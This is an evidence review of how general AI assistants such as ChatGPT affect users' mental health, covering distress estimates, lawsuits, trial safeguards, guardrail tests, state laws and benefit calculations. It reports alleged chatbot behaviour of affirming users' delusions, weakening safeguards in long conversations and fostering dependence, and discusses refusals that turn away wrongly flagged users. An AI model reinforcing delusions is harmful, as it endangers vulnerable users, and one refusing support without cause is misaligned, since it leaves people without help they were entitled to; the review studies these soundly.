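OpenAI can see far more conversations than any researcher. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of weekly users who show signs of serious distress. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's chief executive, cited in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. The third column of the table multiplies the shares by that number, as the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* did for suicidal planning and psychosis.

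| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them more than once. The total number of people could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about 3 million.

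These still seem to be the latest estimates for all users. According to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026.

OpenAI calls such conversations extremely rare, and as a share of users they are. About 1 user in 670 shows explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, but with 800 million users that is about 1.2 million people. The yearly total is higher unless the same people show these signs every week, and it would reach 62 million if they were different people each week. The weekly figure is therefore a poor guide to how many users are ever affected.

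The estimates could also be wrong in either direction. When a condition is rare, even a very accurate test can produce many false positives. Suppose 800,000 of the 800 million users show signs of suicidal planning and OpenAI's software detects 75% of them, or 600,000. If it wrongly flags just 0.075% of everyone else, it adds about another 600,000. The company would count about 1.2 million people, half of them by mistake, while missing 200,000. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The software also can't count people who never tell ChatGPT how they feel.

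None of this shows that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. With 800 million users, it would have many suicidal and psychotic users even if it had no effect on mental health, and more if people tend to open it when they already feel bad, as callers to a suicide hotline do. To find out whether it adds to their distress, researchers would need to compare how often these problems occur in users and in similar people who don't use it, or follow users from before they started.

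Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is different, because people can only develop it by using ChatGPT. But the 0.15% figure doesn't show how many of these people are worse off, since some may have replaced friends with a chatbot while others had no friends to begin with.

### News reports and lawsuits

Families, journalists and lawyers have reported the most serious alleged harms. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026) reviews 71 news articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, covering 36 cases. Of the 61 articles with a clear outcome, 35 described a suicide and 12 a stay in a psychiatric hospital. ChatGPT featured in 51 of the 71 articles, and Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, in 10. These figures count articles, so a case that many outlets covered is counted many times.

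News reports are a poor guide to how often harm occurs or how severe it usually is. Of the 71 articles, 45 had information on legal action, and 42 of those mentioned a lawsuit. Journalists can get names, documents and chat logs from lawsuits, but someone who struggles for a month and recovers is unlikely to sue or make the news. Only 4 of the 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation for what happened, and more than half did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness.

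With so many users, some will die by suicide soon after using ChatGPT whether or not it affects them. If the annual suicide rate among 800 million users were 10 per 100,000, there would be 80,000 deaths a year, or about 1,500 a week. A 1% change in that rate because of ChatGPT would mean 800 more or 800 fewer deaths a year. Journalists could find cases either way, so those cases can't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the rate.

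Individual cases can still show how an assistant might do harm. One alleged way is by agreeing with users' delusions. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports users' accounts of delusions they developed with ChatGPT, and explains that these can arise when a chatbot affirms or encourages grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas. Tests with simulated users make this more plausible. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes one test in which chatbots reinforced delusions to varying degrees, and were more likely to do so when the user only hinted at them. But simulated users can't become ill, so these tests don't show how much such replies affect real people.

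An assistant could also keep people from getting help, either by advising against it or by becoming the only place where they talk. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts before her death, but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. We can't know whether she would have told one of them without ChatGPT, since many people hide such thoughts from everyone. Some families make a stronger claim, and the Australian Psychological Society reports one family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life.

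The third alleged mechanism is that safeguards weaken in long conversations. A chatbot may respond well to a first mention of suicide but less well after hundreds of messages. Of the 29 news articles that gave the length of use, 23 reported months. Diel and colleagues note that replies get worse after several messages in the same chat, while tests with invented patients usually start a new chat. *Governance-ready AI in mental health* distinguishes failures within a single exchange, such as unsafe information for a suicidal user, from harms that build up over many sessions, such as dependence. Developers can test for the first kind with single prompts, but those tests would miss the second.

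### How companies have responded, and what is established

Of the 60 articles that covered the company's response, 27 reported safety updates, 17 reported that the company had not commented, 9 reported a policy change, and 4 reported that the company denied or disputed the claims.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 after consulting more than 170 clinicians. In its own tests with over 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new model gave the desired response 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. For conversations involving psychosis or mania, the figure rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong.

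We can't tell from the remaining failures how often ChatGPT gives a bad answer in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built its tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. The tests measure whether replies meet OpenAI's standards, not whether users end up safer. Those standards are partly a matter of opinion, since clinicians who judged the replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

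The dispute continued after the update. In June 2026, several US states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). In October, Chakarian covered a report that ChatGPT's suicide safeguards for teenagers had failed to alert parents.

Complete chat logs can show what a chatbot wrote, and more than half of the articles with a known source relied mainly on logs or screenshots. Screenshots may leave out earlier messages, though, and only one article relied on police or medical records. Even a full log can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Diel and colleagues say that no court has ruled on the lawsuits' claims. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* summarises a discussion in which panellists thought that chatbots are probably harming people but that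 nobody can measure how much, which seems about right.

### The 2026 review of harms

The broadest survey of this research, by Diel and colleagues, appeared in npj Digital Medicine in August 2026. It covers 119 papers on chatbots based on language models.

| Subject | Papers | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | Arguments and commentary |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Tests of replies to invented patients (18 papers) |
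| Relying on AI for thinking | 15 | Correlations, interviews and three experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | Correlations at a single point in time (19 papers) |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Theory, plus one test with simulated users |

The 22 types of risk and harm listed in the review all come from the 32 papers of argument and commentary. The most frequently mentioned were poor data security (13 papers), false information (12) and bias (12). These counts reflect researchers' concerns rather than observed harm to users. The list includes both harms and conditions that might lead to harm, such as a lack of regulation.

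The strongest evidence concerns thinking and schoolwork, where experiments suggest that people perform worse on later tasks after handing work to a chatbot. Task performance isn't a mental health outcome, so these experiments are little help in judging whether an assistant makes someone more depressed.

There are more papers on emotional dependence, but most can't separate cause from effect. In one survey of 1,000 users, 76% showed light to moderate dependence. The questionnaire may have inflated that figure, because many of these scales use questions adapted from research on smartphone or internet addiction, and nobody has checked them against clinical assessments. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later depression or anxiety. If this finding holds up, much of the link between heavy use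 and poor mental health comes from distressed people turning to chatbots. The finding also fits the randomised trials, in which the AI's manner and the topic of conversation had only modest effects on attachment.

Dependence on a product can still hurt people who were doing well if the product disappears. In another study in the review, 58 users of the companion app Soulmate compared its shutdown to the death of a loved one. Some tried to recreate their companion with another chatbot.

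Diel and colleagues searched only for harms and left out papers on benefits, so they warn against concluding that chatbots are mostly harmful. They also did not assess the papers' quality. The largest gap is in the research on mental health support, where only two of the 29 papers studied conversations between chatbots and patients, and none established whether a bad reply made anyone's symptoms worse.

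## Safeguards used in the trials and the evidence for each

People in trials of online programs and therapy chatbots had protections that most users of a general assistant lack. Researchers screened them, measured their symptoms and often had staff ready to respond in an emergency. If these safeguards prevented much harm, everyday use may be more dangerous than the trials suggest. If they prevented little, adding them to ChatGPT would cost money and reduce users' privacy for little benefit. Most trials can't show how much harm the safeguards prevented, because every participant had the same ones.

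The table sorts safeguards into three grades of evidence. A safeguard counts as tested if researchers compared results with and without it. It counts as "never isolated" if trials included it but nobody measured its separate effect. Companies or lawmakers have proposed or adopted the remaining safeguards without evidence from a trial.

| Grade | Safeguard | Evidence | ChatGPT in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
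| Tested | Encouragement from a person, plus automatic reminders | Fewer people quit; effect on symptoms uncertain | No |
| Tested | Choosing exercises that work | Planning activities seems to help; relaxation may do harm | No set exercises |
| Tested | Safety instructions in the prompt | No detectable change in harmful advice | OpenAI emphasises training instead |
| Never isolated | Excluding people at high risk | Common in trials | No |
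| Never isolated | Repeated symptom questionnaires | Common in trials | No |
| Never isolated | Detecting a crisis and offering helplines | Used in several chatbot trials | Yes |
| Never isolated | Staff who review messages | Therabot's staff corrected 13 responses | Only for some possible emergencies |
| Never isolated | A fixed end date | Nearly universal in program trials | No |
| Proposed | Alerting a relative or friend | None | Optional for adults; parents can get alerts about linked teenagers |
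| Proposed | Suggesting a break | None | In some situations |
| Proposed | A forced pause after repeated crisis messages | None | No |

The tested safeguards mostly concern how much people improve and whether they finish a program. Nobody has shown that any of them prevents suicide attempts or psychosis, and the safeguards meant for emergencies are all in the lower two evidence grades.

### Separating a program into its parts

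An internet CBT program usually combines several techniques with reminders and sometimes a guide, so a trial of the whole program can't show which parts help. *Dismantling, optimising and personalising internet cognitive-behavioural therapy for depression* (Furukawa, Suganuma and colleagues, 2021) estimated the effects of 17 components from 76 trials. It used individual records for 11,704 people in 48 of the trials and relied on published averages for 6,474 people in the other 28.

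They used a component network meta-analysis, which treats the effect of a program as the sum of the effects of its parts. Suppose one trial finds that lessons on questioning negative thoughts lower PHQ-9 scores by 2 points compared with a waiting list. A second trial finds that the same lessons plus activity planning lower them by 3.8 points. The estimated effect of activity planning is then:

3.8 − 2.0 = 1.8 points

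The model combines these indirect estimates with direct comparisons, as other network meta-analyses do, and finds the component effects that best fit all the trials together.

The method assumes that a component adds the same amount to the effect of every program. That would be wrong if, for example, activity planning worked only when someone checked whether people had done the activities. Furukawa and colleagues got similar results when their model allowed pairs of components to affect each other, but they say they may have had too little data to detect such effects.

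The table shows how each component changed the final PHQ-9 score. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms.

| Component | Change in PHQ-9 score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural activation | −1.83 | −2.90 to −0.80 |
| Non-specific effects | −1.41 | −2.52 to −0.30 |
| Human plus automatic encouragement | −0.55 | −1.75 to 0.65 |
| Cognitive restructuring | 0.30 | −0.87 to 1.41 |
| Relaxation | 1.20 | 0.17 to 2.27 |

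Behavioural activation had the clearest benefit of any technique. It means scheduling pleasant or rewarding activities, such as seeing a friend or going for a walk. Cognitive restructuring, in which people learn to question their negative thoughts, had no detectable effect, although it is a traditional part of CBT. The non-specific effects are the placebo effect plus whatever different therapies have in common.

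The finding on relaxation is much weaker than the one on behavioural activation, and only the latter remains significant after a rough correction for testing 17 components. However, an earlier analysis of CBT for panic disorder also found that muscle relaxation was harmful. Relaxation might work against activation in people who already feel flat, or it might take time away from something more useful. The trial reports generally did not describe what the relaxation exercises involved, so the result is no reason to worry about someone who enjoys a breathing exercise.

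The estimates also describe the effect of including a component in a program, whether or not people used it. In trials that reported completion, people finished 72% of the lessons in the median program, but nobody recorded which components each person practised. Cognitive restructuring may be useful but hard to learn from a website. An assistant that can respond to a person's own thoughts might teach it better, although Limbic Care's chatbot did no better than a workbook with the same content.

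An assistant can suggest behavioural activation to a user with low mood, but a conversation about feelings can easily last an hour without producing a plan for the next day. Nobody has tested whether a general assistant that steers people towards activities gets better results than one that doesn't.

### Encouragement and dropout

Encouragement had a clearer effect on dropout than on symptoms. Furukawa and colleagues defined dropout as completing less than 80% of the program, but used the original researchers' definition where they had no individual records. Combining human and automatic encouragement gave an odds ratio for dropout of 0.32 (0.13 to 0.93).

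If that odds ratio applied to app trials, where about 38% of people use the app too little, that share would fall as follows:

Odds without encouragement: 0.38 / 0.62 = 0.61

Odds with encouragement: 0.61 × 0.32 = 0.20

Share who drop out: 0.20 / 1.20 = 16%

So 22 fewer people per 100 would drop out. The interval is wide, from 2 fewer to 31 fewer, because only 15 trials contributed to this result. The estimates for each kind of encouragement alone were too imprecise to show which matters more.

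In this analysis, encouragement meant prompts to continue with the program, without any discussion of its content. A company could easily automate part of this, but the reminder's purpose matters. Asking whether someone took the walk they planned might help them practise, while inviting them back for another chat might only keep them chatting.

### What a guide does

A guide in an online program typically writes once a week to comment on the person's completed exercises, explain what comes next and encourage them to continue, according to *IAPT and the internet*, an article on guided treatment in England's public talking therapy service. Some programs have more contact, including phone calls in which the guide helps plan an exercise around a particular fear.

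Furukawa and colleagues separated encouragement from guidance about the content of the treatment. For people who started with a PHQ-9 score of 25, human encouragement lowered the final score by an estimated 0.5 points, and encouragement plus therapeutic guidance lowered it by an estimated 0.6. Guidance therefore seemed to add almost nothing, but both intervals included zero and were too wide to rule out a useful effect of either kind of support.

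These estimates are much lower than the 2.2 points that the other 2021 analysis gave for a guide at the same severity. Part of the gap may come from differences in content. Relaxation was part of 48% of programs without any human support, but only 20% of those with both encouragement and therapeutic guidance. If relaxation raises scores by 1.2 points, this difference alone would make guided programs look better by:

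(0.48 − 0.20) × 1.2 = 0.3 points

That explains only a small part of the gap, and it can't affect trials in which both groups got the same lessons. It therefore remains uncertain how much a guide helps severely depressed people.

### Whether the guide must be a clinician

The most detailed test of whether a guide's qualifications matter is *Internet Treatment for Depression* (Titov, Andrews and colleagues, 2010). The researchers randomly assigned 141 Australians with major depression to a program guided by a psychiatrist, the same program guided by a technician, or a waiting list. The technician managed an anxiety clinic and had no qualifications in health care or counselling.

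The technician emailed or phoned each person once a week. She had a script that listed the topics of each lesson and the activities to encourage. She referred people with questions to the course materials where possible, and she was not allowed to give clinical advice. The psychiatrist could answer questions in full, help people set goals and solve problems, and reply to posts in an online forum. Both guides had a limit of ten minutes per person per week, and used about 60 minutes per person over the eight weeks.

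| | Technician | Psychiatrist | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 before | 14.2 | 14.2 | 13.4 |
| PHQ-9 after | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.0 |
| PHQ-9 four months later | 6.5 | 8.7 | Not measured |
| Completed all six lessons on time | 80% | 70% | Not applicable |

The two guided groups did about equally well after treatment, and the technician's group was doing better four months later. But the trial had only one technician and one psychiatrist, so it can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the individual. The technician may have been very good at encouraging people to continue.

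Other trials had similar results. *Internet Treatment for Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Robinson, Titov and colleagues, 2010) used the same design with 150 people. *The Effects of Nonclinician Guidance on Effectiveness and Process Outcomes* (Leung, Pei and colleagues, 2022) pooled these two trials with a third, on obsessive compulsive disorder. In the pooled data, clinicians got slightly better results than non-clinicians, by 0.08 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 in favour of non-clinicians to 0.17 in favour of clinicians.

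That interval looks too narrow. The three trials had only 243 people in the relevant groups, and a sample that size would normally give an interval of about 0.25 on either side of the estimate. The three results happened to be very similar, which can cause some statistical methods to give intervals that are too narrow. With the wider interval, clinicians could be better by up to about 0.33, or 1.7 points on the PHQ-9.

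Leung and colleagues also found that programs with a non-clinician guide outperformed unguided ones by 0.17 (0.11 to 0.23). This evidence is also weaker than it looks, because about three-quarters of the participants were in one trial on quitting smoking, where 14% of those with a guide had quit, compared with 11% of those without one.

A guide probably doesn't need to be a clinician, but this evidence doesn't show that a service can do without clinicians. The psychiatrist supervised the technician, who had to report any sign that a participant was getting worse. Every participant had also passed a screening questionnaire and a diagnostic interview by phone.

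An hour of guidance per person over eight weeks is 7.5 minutes a week, so a guide with 30 hours of contact time a week could support 240 people at once. Even with this little support per person, a million users would need about 4,200 guides, which is feasible for a health service but very different from how companies run general assistants.

### Excluding people at high risk

*The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* found that the 23 studies it reviewed reduced risk mainly by excluding high-risk groups. Eight of the studies collected no safety data, so they did not check whether harm occurred despite this safeguard. The review also found six of the programs available to the public. All six stated whom they were and were not suitable for, but the review found no sign that anyone continued to assess their safety after release.

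Titov and colleagues excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, those with PHQ-9 scores above 23, and those who had suicidal thoughts nearly every day. These people got an on-screen message and an email advising them to talk to their doctor. Campellone's trial of generative and scripted versions of Woebot excluded people who had a suicidal plan or intent, or had attempted suicide in the past year.

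Excluding the people most likely to have an emergency almost certainly reduces the number of emergencies in a trial, but that doesn't mean it improves anyone's health. A person excluded for suicidal thoughts still has them, and the researchers no longer observe what happens. A trial comparing a program with and without exclusions would have to follow the excluded people too, and nobody seems to have run one.

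Excluding people from the trials also limits what the trials can predict. *A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support* found that 35 of 36 studies in which people used a generative AI system recruited participants without a diagnosed mental disorder. Of the 132 studies the review covered, only 18% had a protocol for detecting risk and 16% had one for potentially harmful content.

### Symptom checks, crisis procedures and end dates

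Researchers measure symptoms repeatedly to find out whether a treatment works, but the scores can also show that someone is getting worse. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* (Villarreal-Zegarra, Paredes-Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot designed to use scores this way. Users complete the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 and rate their mood at each login. If someone reports suicidal thoughts in the questionnaire or in conversation, the software emails the clinical team and shows the user where to get help.

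Four members of the research team tested the chatbot by playing invented patients, so the study can't show whether the alerts would help anyone. The chatbot also needs a clinical team to email. It is meant for people already in therapy or taking medication, whereas many users of general assistants have no clinician.

The Kai and Therabot studies and the Rosie pilot all had staff ready to respond to emergencies, but none had a comparison group that used the same chatbot without this support. Researchers could not ethically ignore suicidal messages from a comparison group, but they could compare two reasonable responses, such as an on-screen helpline number and a phone call from a trained person.

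Staff review is easier to evaluate because researchers can at least count the mistakes it catches, as Therabot's team did. But a correction may arrive after the user has acted on the original advice, and nobody has measured whether corrections affect users' outcomes.

A fixed end date may limit dependence and gives people a natural point to consider other treatment, but no trial seems to have compared the same chatbot with and without one. One drawback is that some people grieve when they lose a chatbot, as users of Soulmate did. Announcing the end date from the start, as therapists do, might help, but this is also untested for general assistants.

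### Tests of software guardrails

Guardrails are rules and filters that limit what a chatbot accepts or writes. The Woebot trial used several. Software first checked each message for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or others. If it found any, it offered a list of helplines and did not pass the message to the language model. A second check sent people back to the exercise if they had gone off topic. The model's instructions ruled out medical advice, diagnosis and offensive language. Further checks looked for banned words and harmful content before the user saw a reply.

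Before the trial, testers played 42 invented users and found no violations. Afterwards, the company's staff reviewed all 2,207 of the model's responses to the 81 people in the generative group and again found none. Four responses were undesirable but broke no rule. In three, the chatbot answered a Spanish speaker in Spanish. In the fourth, it told a user with a hangover that drinking too much can mean having fun and making memories.

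By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.14%, or about one response in 740. The trial also didn't isolate the effect of the guardrails, because the comparison group used a scripted chatbot instead of a generative one without guardrails. The lack of violations may mean that the filters worked, or that the model would seldom have broken the rules without them.

The result is also hard to apply to ChatGPT. Woebot used the language model only within a few short exercises, and participants never had direct access to it. A general assistant can't refuse every off-topic message, since people use it for any topic.

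In the GPT-4o advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues tested one guardrail by randomly assigning people in the advice groups to a version with either minimal safety instructions or detailed ones based on principles from psychological therapy. A separate model checked every reply, and the system replaced any that looked harmful before the user saw it. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of all messages contained potentially harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (about 1%) would have seen at least one such message.

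The safety instructions made no detectable difference to the rate. This is only weak evidence that the instructions don't work, because harmful messages were so rare. Even a drop from about 15 people affected to 7 would occur by chance more than one time in ten. GPT-4o also had safety training before the trial, so the comparison only shows what extra instructions add to a model that already gives mostly acceptable advice.

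The filter looks more promising, but it has not been fully tested either. It classified advice as safe or harmful with 96% accuracy on a validation set that licensed professionals had graded. In the trial, the researchers reviewed only the replies it flagged, so the 0.09% leaves out any harmful messages it missed. Everyone had the filter, so the trial can't show whether blocking those replies prevented harm.

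The rates of bad responses in these trials are fairly similar. Staff corrected about 0.05% of responses in the Therabot trial, the rate was 0.09% in the GPT-4o trial, and the Woebot result is compatible with anything up to 0.14%. The definitions differed, though, and none of the studies focused on people in crisis, for whom the rate may be much higher. Even a low rate per message matters for regular users. Someone who had one 20-minute conversation a week, each with a 1% chance of a potentially harmful reply, would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one such reply in a year.

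### What ChatGPT offers

OpenAI has added safeguards for emergencies, but not the screening, symptom checks or human guidance used in trials. ChatGPT shows local helplines, refuses to give instructions for suicide or self-harm, and sometimes suggests a break after long use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a newer feature that lets adults name a friend or relative for OpenAI to alert in an emergency.

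The chosen contact has to accept an invitation within a week. If software later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk is serious, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason for concern but no part of the chat. Parents can get similar alerts about a teenager whose account is linked to theirs.

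ChatGPT's feature combines automatic detection with human review and involves someone who can visit or call. OpenAI bases the feature on evidence that social connection protects against suicide, but this doesn't show that a notification does. The feature works only for people who set it up in advance. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) points out that setting it up may be difficult for someone already in crisis.

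If human reviewers spent five minutes on each of the roughly 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning in a week, they would need 100,000 hours a week, which is the work of about 2,900 full-time staff. OpenAI describes its reviewers as a small team, so the feature probably depends on few people enrolling or on a high threshold for review.

### What the law requires

According to Moen's *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (2026), the United States has no federal statute on AI therapy, but many states have passed laws. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the state laws that cover chatbots people talk to over time. As of September 2026, such laws were in force in New York, California and Hawaii, and nine more states' laws were due to take effect in 2027.

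All 12 laws require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require additional steps when someone shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. California also requires companies to report to its Office of Suicide Prevention, as Davis Polk's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* explains. These reports could help researchers learn how often chatbots refer people to crisis services, but not whether the referrals help.

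It isn't always clear whether a law covers a general assistant. Most of the 12 laws apply only to chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader and cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses.

States have recently added stricter rules for minors. A California law signed in September 2026 limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Companies that fail to act could be liable. In October, New York banned 12 categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, starting 1 January 2027. Companies will have to check users' ages, according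 to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

A separate group of state laws covers AI therapy. Nevada bars companies from offering an AI "specifically programmed" to provide professional mental health care, and Illinois bars AI from therapeutic communication with clients in therapy settings, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Tobey and colleagues count at least eight state laws of this kind, which apply to chatbots that companies design for mental health or present as able to provide mental health care. These laws may therefore restrict a therapy chatbot that has been tested in a randomised trial more than a general assistant that people use for therapy without such a trial.

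The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes a bill that would make a companion chatbot pause after two credible expressions of crisis within 72 hours and direct the user to a suicide hotline. The pause might prompt someone to call, or it might cut them off from the only place where they have talked about suicide. No trial shows which happens more often.

### The costs of screening

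To detect a crisis, a company has to infer users' mental health from what they write. Hanson notes in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that some states treat such inferences as protected health data, even if the user never stated a diagnosis. One law may then require companies to collect sensitive information while another restricts what they can do with it. Users may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect a stranger to read their messages. Alerting a parent could get a teenager help, but it could also reveal a secret to a parent the teenager is afraid of.

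Detection is also unreliable. Hanson knows of no widely validated method for predicting suicide or self-harm at scale outside clinical settings. Language models often recognise explicit plans but can miss vaguer signs. In one test, a person wrote that they had been wondering about death, but not about how or when it would happen. The model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources. A more sensitive system would catch more such messages but also flag novelists, grieving relatives and people who use phrases like "this homework is killing me". Companies that face lawsuits for missing a case have a reason to accept many false alarms.

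The harm from a false alarm depends on how the assistant responds. An unnecessary helpline number is a small annoyance, but refusing to continue the conversation is more serious. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant for support, and 20 of them are at high risk. A screening test that catches 80% of those at high risk and wrongly flags 5% of the others would correctly flag 16 people and wrongly flag 49. If the assistant turned away everyone flagged, about three-quarters of them would lose access by mistake, and the test would still miss four people at high risk.

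A general AI assistant's refusal may do harm even when it is correct. A clinical trial can turn people away and advise them to see a doctor because it is one small study among other sources of help. But if an assistant refuses people who have nowhere else to turn, they could move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards or learn not to mention suicide.

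## Estimated benefits and harms for people who use general assistants for support

This section estimates outcomes for a hypothetical group of 1,000 adults with mild to moderate symptoms of depression (PHQ-9 scores from 5 to 14, averaging 10) who spend one month using a general assistant for support whenever they feel like it. No trial has compared such people with similar people who have no assistant, so the estimates have to combine trials of other products with the few trials of ChatGPT.

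The calculation assumes that PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5, and that 200 of the 1,000 people would improve enough without the assistant to count as better. It also assumes at first that nobody is at high risk of suicide or psychosis, and that people keep whatever other help they have. Neither of these last two assumptions is safe, and relaxing them changes the answer a lot.

### A prediction from program trials

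The benefit estimate starts from the effect of unguided internet CBT on depression. *Current state of scientific evidence on Internet-based interventions* gives a 2017 estimate of this effect size as 0.27 (interval 0.17 to 0.37). That is about 1.4 PHQ-9 points (0.9 to 1.9). Internet CBT programs usually last longer than a month, but most app trials followed people for four weeks or less and found about the same effect, so the benefit estimate includes no reduction for duration.

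The estimate doesn't need adjusting for severity either, because in the 2021 analysis by Karyotaki and colleagues, the unguided program's benefit over usual care was about one point for both mildly and severely depressed people.

The comparison group matters more. Unguided programs lowered scores by 0.9 points compared with usual care and by 2.5 points compared with a waiting list. Most of the 1,000 people will go on doing what they usually do, which for some includes seeing a doctor and for others means getting no help at all. Giving usual care three-quarters of the weight and the waiting list one-quarter gives:

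0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 1.3 points

These weights are a judgement. Cuijpers and colleagues accept that waiting lists inflate the benefit of therapy, so the 2.5 should get little weight. But the ranking of control groups isn't fully settled. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* reports that, in a review by Mohr and colleagues, treatments showed about the same benefit over usual care as over waiting lists.

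The last step allows for people using an assistant less than trial participants use a program. Participants in unguided programs completed 54% of their sessions on average, compared with 76% in guided ones. The 1.3 points is already an average over users and non-users, because Karyotaki and colleagues kept everyone in the analysis, including people who barely opened the program. Multiplying 1.3 by 0.54, which gives 0.7 points, would therefore count non-use twice.

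Only the difference between use in trials and everyday use should count. Suppose people use an assistant for support half as much as participants use a program. If benefit were proportional to use, it would fall by half, to 0.65 points. If it didn't depend on use at all, it would stay at 1.3. The link between use and improvement in program and app trials is weak, so a fall of a quarter is a reasonable middle value:

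1.3 × 0.75 = 1.0 points

All 1,000 people have used the assistant at least once, but in app trials about 8% of the people assigned to a program never started it. Leaving those people out would raise the effect by less than a tenth. The estimate does not include this correction because the other assumptions are much less certain.

### How the prediction compares with trials of ChatGPT

The 1.0 points can't be compared directly with the results of the ChatGPT trials, because those trials' control groups were waiting for a chatbot or had been promised one, and the researchers told participants how often to use ChatGPT or tracked how often they used it. Under those conditions, the program trials predict the full waiting-list effect of 2.5 points.

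| | PHQ-9 points in favour of the program or ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Prediction from unguided programs | 2.5 (1.8 to 3.2) |
| ChatGPT in the trial by Kuta and colleagues | 2.5 (0.3 to 4.6) |
| ChatGPT in the trial by Zhu and colleagues | 0.8 (roughly −0.7 to 2.4) |
| Average of the two ChatGPT trials | 1.4 (0.2 to 2.6) |

The prediction was right about the direction of the effect and almost exactly matched the result from Kuta and colleagues. Some of that match may be luck, since ChatGPT had a much smaller effect on their other depression scale. The prediction was about three times too high for the trial by Zhu and colleagues.

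The prediction was less accurate about how much people would use the assistant. People in unguided programs complete about half of their sessions, but 62% of the ChatGPT group said they had finished all nine. An assistant on someone's phone may be easier to return to than a course, at least over three weeks with reminders twice a week.

The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues gives a less favourable result. People who discussed emotional matters with an AI every weekday ended up only 0.01 standard deviations better off than people who had one conversation, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.07. Besides the lack of random assignment in this comparison, the participants were a cross-section of UK adults, most of whom probably had few symptoms to relieve. If a quarter of them had symptoms and only that quarter benefited, by the predicted 1.3 points or 0.26 standard deviations, the average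 over everyone would be:

0.25 × 0.26 = 0.065 standard deviations

That is just inside the interval, so the result is compatible with the prediction, but it fits a smaller benefit better and no benefit best.

Together, the two ChatGPT trials found 56% of the predicted effect (1.4 / 2.5). The central estimate gives this result only partial weight, because it comes from two trials, one with an odd result for its e-book group. It assumes that a general assistant has 80% of the effect of an unguided program, which is about halfway between 56% and 100%.

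Newer assistants might do better than the GPT-4o models used in most of these trials. Luettgau and colleagues found that people whose AI had personal information about them scored 0.05 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.08) higher on well-being two to three weeks later than people whose AI didn't. Many commercial assistants now store such information in memory. But a gain of 0.05 standard deviations would be only a quarter of a point on the PHQ-9, and Kirk and colleagues found no benefit from memory.

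### Low, central and high values

The final estimate is the product of three numbers: a program's benefit, the share of that benefit that remains in everyday use, and the value of an assistant relative to a program.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of an unguided program | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share that survives everyday use | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Assistant relative to a program | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
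| **Benefit in PHQ-9 points** | **0** | **0.8** | **2.5** |
| **Additional people improved per 1,000** | **0** | **about 50** | **about 170** |

In the central case, about 250 of the 1,000 people improve enough to count, compared with 200 without the assistant. Someone who says that ChatGPT helped them through a bad month may be right, but by this estimate four out of five people who improve while using it would have improved anyway.

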